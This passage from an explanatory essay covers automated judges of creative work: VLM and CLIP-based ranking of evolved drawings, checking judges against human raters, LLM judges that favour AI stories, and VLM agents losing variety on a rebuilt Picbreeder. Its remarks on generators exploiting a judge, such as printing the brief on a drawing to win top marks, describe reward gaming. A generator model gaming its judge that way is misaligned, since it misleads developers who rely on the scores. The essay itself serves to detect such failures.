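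They compared two ways of ranking the drawings. CLIP-IQA, a pointwise method, uses CLIP to measure how close a picture is to the words "Good Design" and "Bad Design", and converts the result to a score from 0 to 1. In the pairwise method, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B takes the role of an art critic, describes two drawings, gives a reason and then picks one or declares a draw. The Glicko system turns these results into a ranking.

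Glicko, a rating system from competitive games, gives each player (here, each drawing) a rating and a measure of how uncertain that rating is. After each set of matches, it updates the ratings based on the results and the strength of the opponents, and it changes more uncertain ratings by larger amounts.

As a benchmark, the artist made 1,500 comparisons among 100 drawings, which Glicko also turned into a ranking. The table shows how well the automatic rankings matched the artist's. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's overlap scores.

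| Method | Rank correlation with the artist | Shared drawings in the top 10 | Shared drawings in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 1 | 9 |
| VLM, all 4,950 pairs | 0.80 | 1 | 9 |
| VLM, 10% of pairs | 0.75 | about 2 | about 8 |
| VLM, all pairs, no descriptions or reasons | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning version of the VLM, all pairs | 0.76 | 2 | 10 |

Although the full VLM ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the artist's, its top ten matched the artist's no better than chance, since two random lists of ten from 100 drawings would share one on average. Their top fives had no drawings in common. The benchmark mixed curated drawings with random ones, many of them messy, and most of the correlation probably comes from telling these apart. That is useful for throwing out bad drawings, but a search also needs to find the best ones. The artist's top ten may also be unreliable, since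 each drawing appeared in only about 30 comparisons and the paper gives no measure of the artist's consistency.

Pairwise comparison was much slower for almost no gain on the benchmark. Ranking the 100 drawings took about 16 minutes with the VLM and less than a second with CLIP-IQA. Comparing only half the pairs would halve the time and lower the correlation by 0.01.

The artist still preferred the VLM, because changing its prompt seemed to change what evolved. Prompting it for butterfly-like forms produced them, while prompting CLIP-IQA for "insect-like form" made little visible difference. However, the general art-critic prompt gave better results than prompts for particular forms such as insects, birds or trees. The drawings also tended to become too dark and dense after several generations, and prompting the VLM to avoid dense designs didn't fully stop this.

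Krol and McCormack note that comparing each drawing with many others reduces the effect of the VLM's occasional errors, but this doesn't help with a steady preference for dark drawings. When the VLM compares the drawings only with each other, one of them always ranks first, so you can't tell from the ranking that the whole population is getting darker.

Hand-picked examples could help here, though Krol and McCormack didn't try them. The artist could enter ten favourite drawings in every generation's contest. Adding them to the default population of 26 would raise the number of pairs from 325 to 630 and the judging time from about one minute to two. If the favourites fell in the ranking while the new drawings grew darker, the artist would know to stop and look, though the favourites wouldn't correct the VLM's preference.

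## Checking the judge against people, and where automated scores stop

A judge that nobody can fool may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a judge rejects every blank canvas and printed brief, but gives its best marks to whichever real drawing has the most detail. Nobody has gamed it, but it is no use to a developer looking for good drawings. Rewording the prompt, adding penalties and comparing with hand-picked examples can all make a judge harder to fool, but the developer can only learn whether its marks follow quality by asking people.

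### Rating two samples blind

1. Choose raters who resemble the people the work is for. Give them the same briefs and the same question as the judge, and write down beforehand what result would count as a failure.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs, which shows how the judge does on typical work. Separately, take the top-scoring outputs, since these are what a search keeps and training reinforces. Add some outputs that the generator made for the same briefs before any optimisation.
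3. Shuffle everything together and hide the scores and sources. Have about five people rate each work without conferring.
4. Before looking at the judge's marks, measure how well the raters agree with one another.
5. On the random sample, correlate the judge's marks with the raters' averages. On the top scorers, check whether people rate them higher than the older outputs. A correlation is little use there, because the judge has given all the top scorers nearly the same mark.
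6. Repeat with new outputs after each round of optimisation, because the old samples can't contain the new exploits.

With 50 works in each of the three groups and five ratings per work, this takes 750 human ratings, or about 12 hours at a minute each. Most teams can do that after each round, though not at each training step.

People need to check a separate sample of the highest-scoring works, because a judge can agree closely with people on average and still be wrong about all of these. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 drawings from 1 to 10. It gives 990 of them the same mark as people do, with 110 drawings at each mark from 1 to 9. The other ten have the brief printed on them, and the judge gives them a 10 where people give them a 1. The correlation between the judge's marks and people's is 0.94, which almost anyone would accept, yet the judge is wrong about all ten of its highest-scoring drawings.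 A random sample of 50 drawings has about a 60% chance of including none of those ten, while a sample of the judge's top 20 would include them all.

The raters' agreement matters because it limits how well any judge can do. If the marks of two raters typically correlate at $r$, and the developer averages $k$ raters per work, then even a judge that knew the public's average opinion perfectly would reach a correlation of only about

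$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.3$, this limit is 0.68 for two raters, 0.83 for five and 0.90 for ten. A judge that scores 0.6 is therefore close to the limit against two such raters but has a lot of room to improve against ten. The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise, which isn't always right for creative work.

### A judge that gave 100 stories the same mark

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested a text-only judge in this way, though without any optimisation. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 readers and the judge, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, marked the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and fluency.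 Neither the readers nor the judge was told who had written each story.

The readers gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave every AI story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90. It also gave every AI story full marks for originality, value, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency. A developer couldn't use such marks to choose the best of the 100 stories or to train a model with GRPO.

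Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards AI writing. It is hard to tell whether the creativity scores show such a bias. The judge's gap between the two sets was 0.10 and the readers' was 0.11, but the judge could not score above 5, which left no room for a bigger gap. The bias is clearer for novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15. They also call it self-preference, but none of the five models that wrote the stories is a Llama, so a bias towards AI prose in general seems a better description.

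The judge's marks varied among the human stories but followed the readers' marks only loosely. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity marks also seemed to measure something different from the readers'. They were most closely related to its marks for elaboration and had no clear relation to its marks for surprise, whereas the readers' creativity marks were related to all ten other qualities.

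Replacing the judge with a formula wouldn't have helped. Tutone and colleagues calculated seven automatic scores for each story, and most had correlations with the readers' marks between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text doesn't appear word for word on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' marks for creativity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and readers found the less predictable stories slightly less effective. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and the readers' marks for elaboration.

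They conclude that AI judges are fundamentally unreliable for assessing creativity without people, but a test of one judge can't support so broad a claim. Each story had only about 2.2 readers, and the paper doesn't report how well those readers agreed, so we can't tell how high the correlations could have been. More than 90% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have removed some of their differences from AI prose. The judge also had to mark whether each story suited its writing prompt, but its instructions didn't include the prompt. But none of these problems explains why the judge gave stories by five different models the same mark for creativity, so the warning about this judge still holds.

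### Experts and the public on opposite sides

The readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues formed one mixed group. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, separated experts from the other judges and found that the two groups reached opposite verdicts. They asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of about five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience acted as the experts. The other judges were 96 members of the public and three AI models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

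Each cell shows the average mark out of 5 for the human stories, then for the AI stories:

| Quality | Experts | Public | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 / 2.33 | 2.45 / 3.65 | 2.41 / 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 / 2.70 | 2.48 / 3.47 | 2.33 / 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 1.68 | 2.21 / 2.96 | 2.01 / 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 / 2.17 | 2.70 / 3.33 | 2.86 / 4.14 |

The experts preferred the human stories on every quality. The public preferred the AI stories, and the AI judges preferred them by an even wider margin. Nobody had tried to fool the judges, and all the stories were real attempts at the task.

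The AI judges also agreed with one another more than the experts or the public did. Their reliability, a measure of this agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 0.94 for these four qualities, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the public. A developer who checked three AI judges only against one another would have been very confident in a ranking that the experts would have reversed.

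Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for features of the stories that predicted each group's creativity marks. For the experts, the best predictor of a high mark was how much a story differed from the others written from the same three words. For the public and the AI judges, such differences predicted a lower mark, and using more distinct words predicted a higher one. The analysis doesn't control for who wrote each story, so it can't establish that the AI judges reward wordiness and sameness. The AI stories were wordier and more alike, and any group that preferred them, for whatever reason, would show the same pattern.

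The experts may also have preferred the human stories partly because they read more stories than the public did. Each expert marked all 431, while each member of the public marked about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Someone who reads every story will get tired of that phrase, which a reader of 14 may never notice. A developer who wants raters to notice a generator's habits should therefore give each rater plenty of its work.

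The experts guessed correctly 94% of the time whether a person or a model had written a story, so hiding the source mostly didn't work. A dislike of AI writing could have lowered the marks they gave the AI stories. The public guessed correctly 81% of the time but still preferred the AI stories.

Ismayilzada and colleagues side with the experts, citing research that finds them more reliable judges of creativity. That seems right for a literary magazine, but the public's opinion may matter more for an app that writes bedtime stories. The AI judges at least got the direction of that opinion right on the stories in this study. The result also depends on stories of only five sentences, written by models that are now old. Still, the choice of raters can clearly reverse the conclusion about whether an AI judge is accurate, so the developer should choose them before seeing any results.

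### Where a judge comes close to people

The best case for automated judging of visual art probably comes from a judge that educators helped to train. *KidsArtBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,046 artworks by children aged 5 to 15, mostly from eastern China. At least two art educators from a panel of twelve marked each work from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

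With prompting alone, even the best of eight open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed only moderately with the panel's marks, at an average rank correlation of 0.49. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-30B, did worse than the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model on about 80% of the artworks, training a separate small set of added weights for each quality. Its average correlation on the test works rose from 0.42 to 0.65.

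Two practising art teachers also marked the test works, to show how well people would do. The table shows rank correlations with the panel's marks, and its last column gives the correlation for whichever teacher did better on each quality.

| Quality | 7B model, prompted | 7B model, fine-tuned | Better teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Deformation (creative reinterpretation of reality) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
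| Imagination | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Colour richness | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Colour contrast | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Line combination | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Line texture | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Picture organisation | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Transformation (rendering of abstract ideas) | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The human correlation averaged 0.60 across both teachers, so the fine-tuned judge did slightly better than a typical teacher. Taking the better teacher on each quality raises the average to about 0.75, which the judge didn't reach. The judge also had the advantage of learning from more than 800 works marked by the same panel, so it could pick up the panel's habits. The result is still good, because the judge matched or nearly matched the better teacher on imagination, one of the last qualities I would expect a small model to learn.

 

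Children in the first three grades, whose drawings tend to be more abstract and irregular, made about 60% of the artworks but 88% of those with the most remaining errors. A developer who checked only the overall average could miss that the judge is much less reliable for the youngest artists. Nobody has tested this judge on drawings optimised to score well, so its agreement with teachers on ordinary drawings doesn't show that it would stay reliable under optimisation.

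The other strong argument for automation is that it saves human labor. Tutone and colleagues needed 115 volunteers to get about two sets of ratings per story, while their judge marked every story three times on all eleven qualities, for a total of 6,600 marks. An AI judge can also apply the same standard all day. The two art teachers differed a good deal, and a panel of tired volunteers would probably differ more.

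It makes sense to have the judge reject the bad work and people choose from the rest. A judge can do the first task and still fail at the second, as the VLM seems to have done with Krol and McCormack's abstract drawings.

### Whose taste a single score represents

When raters disagree, a developer usually averages their marks or takes a majority vote. This works if the disagreement is noise, but it can fail badly if people want different things. Suppose six people in ten give ornate drawings a 5 and sparse ones a 2, and the other four do the reverse. Ornate drawings average 3.8 and sparse ones 3.2, so a judge that predicts the average perfectly will choose the ornate drawing every time, and four people in ten will always get the one they like less. A bland drawing that everyone gives a 4 would beat both, even though everyone prefers one of the other two.

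Disagreement on this scale is common among experts. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used 48 stories from an earlier study, some from the New Yorker and the rest by older AI models. Three creative-writing experts had answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it avoids clichés. Their agreement averaged 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.27 on whether the story is coherent to 0.66 on whether its theme is original. Part of this agreement may just reflect that the AI stories passed far fewer of these tests than the New Yorker stories. The earlier study's three AI judges agreed with the experts hardly more than they would by chance, but they were also older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Claude).

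Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues warn that a majority vote can erase meaningful disagreement, so they trained small text models to predict each expert's own verdicts. They added a "curiosity" signal that measures how much an expert's written explanation changes the model's assessment of a story. On five of the more subjective questions, the models' predictions had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.61 with individual experts' verdicts. GPT-5, given one example of the expert's verdicts, reached 0.24.

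The evidence for this idea is weak. A plain classifier that received only the story, the question and the expert's identifying number did better than the curiosity method at the two smallest model sizes and worse at the two larger ones. No comparison model was tested without the expert's number, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from personal taste. The original collection had ten experts, but the models received only a number from 1 to 3, and it isn't clear that "expert 1" was the same person from one story to the next.

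A developer can act on the idea without training anything, by keeping each rater's marks separate and calculating the judge's agreement with each person as well as with the average. If the judge agrees at 0.7 with some raters and 0.1 with others, the developer can find out what the two groups like, then either build a judge for each group or keep one judge and be open about whose taste it follows. The watercolour project was open about having one person pick its reference paintings.

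### When the scores stay high and the variety goes

All these checks look at one work at a time. A generator can pass them while making the same good picture again and again.

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, shows how much variety people can produce. A small neural network drew each picture. Users picked the pictures they liked, the site bred mutated copies, and after some rounds a user could publish a favourite for others to continue from. Nobody set a goal, but faces, cars and skulls appeared. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site with VLM agents, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the users. In each session an agent chose among 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, then published one. Separate VLM calls rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings helped determine which ones later agents saw.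 Each set-up had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

They measured variety in several ways. For visual spread, they turned each picture into a vector, picked 100 pictures that were as far apart as possible, and found the largest distance from any other picture to the nearest of those 100. Caption spread is the same calculation on one-sentence descriptions written by a VLM. Tree balance is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

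| Who chose the pictures | Visual spread | Caption spread | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| VLM agents | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| VLM agents with 10 personas | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| VLM agents with 100 personas | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| VLM agents with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

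Without personas, the agents' archives were hardly more varied than random ones, although they contained more recognisable objects. The agents repeatedly bred from the same favourites and published dozens of near-identical foxes and fishbones. They moved in smaller steps than people did. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents reached a similar car from a bird, by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

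Letting the agents remember more made one kind of repetition worse. When they could see their last ten turns, several archives filled with almost photographic soda-can lids. In one run shown on the researchers' interactive page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), every picture in the top-rated list was a can lid with an average rating of 5.00. A person who rated those lids one by one might also give them high marks, since the repetition is visible only in the list as a whole.

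Each persona was a single sentence written by another language model, describing a taste such as a liking for images that evoke campfire smoke, and each session drew one at random. With only ten personas, each agent settled into its own narrow range of images. One looking for the dry red of terracotta published many nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personas, the spread of captions matched that of the human archive, but between 10% and 20% of the images were fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that don't look like anything. Such patterns were almost absent from the other set-ups.

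That is 200 to 400 pictures in an archive of 2,000, which may be enough to raise a measure of spread based on 100 pictures. Because a VLM wrote the captions, any noise it describes in many different ways will count as variety. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial attacks, and suggest that agents playing a role may tend to read their persona's wishes into an abstract image. They haven't tested this, and no independent group of people rated the pictures.

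The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to the agents, because their instructions told them to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. This could have encouraged them to settle on foxes and cans. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, nevertheless describes a process with no target image and no explicit definition of progress. A stronger model may not help, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. The automated version was also expensive, with a run of about 10,000 pictures with full memory costing around $10,000 in model calls.

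A developer can easily add a check for variety to the human ratings. The developer puts 100 random outputs from the current generator in one grid and 100 from an earlier version in another, using the same briefs for both. People then say which grid has more distinct ideas and which they would rather keep, without being told which version made each. The can lids would lose on the first question. The grey patterns might win on that question but would probably lose on the second.
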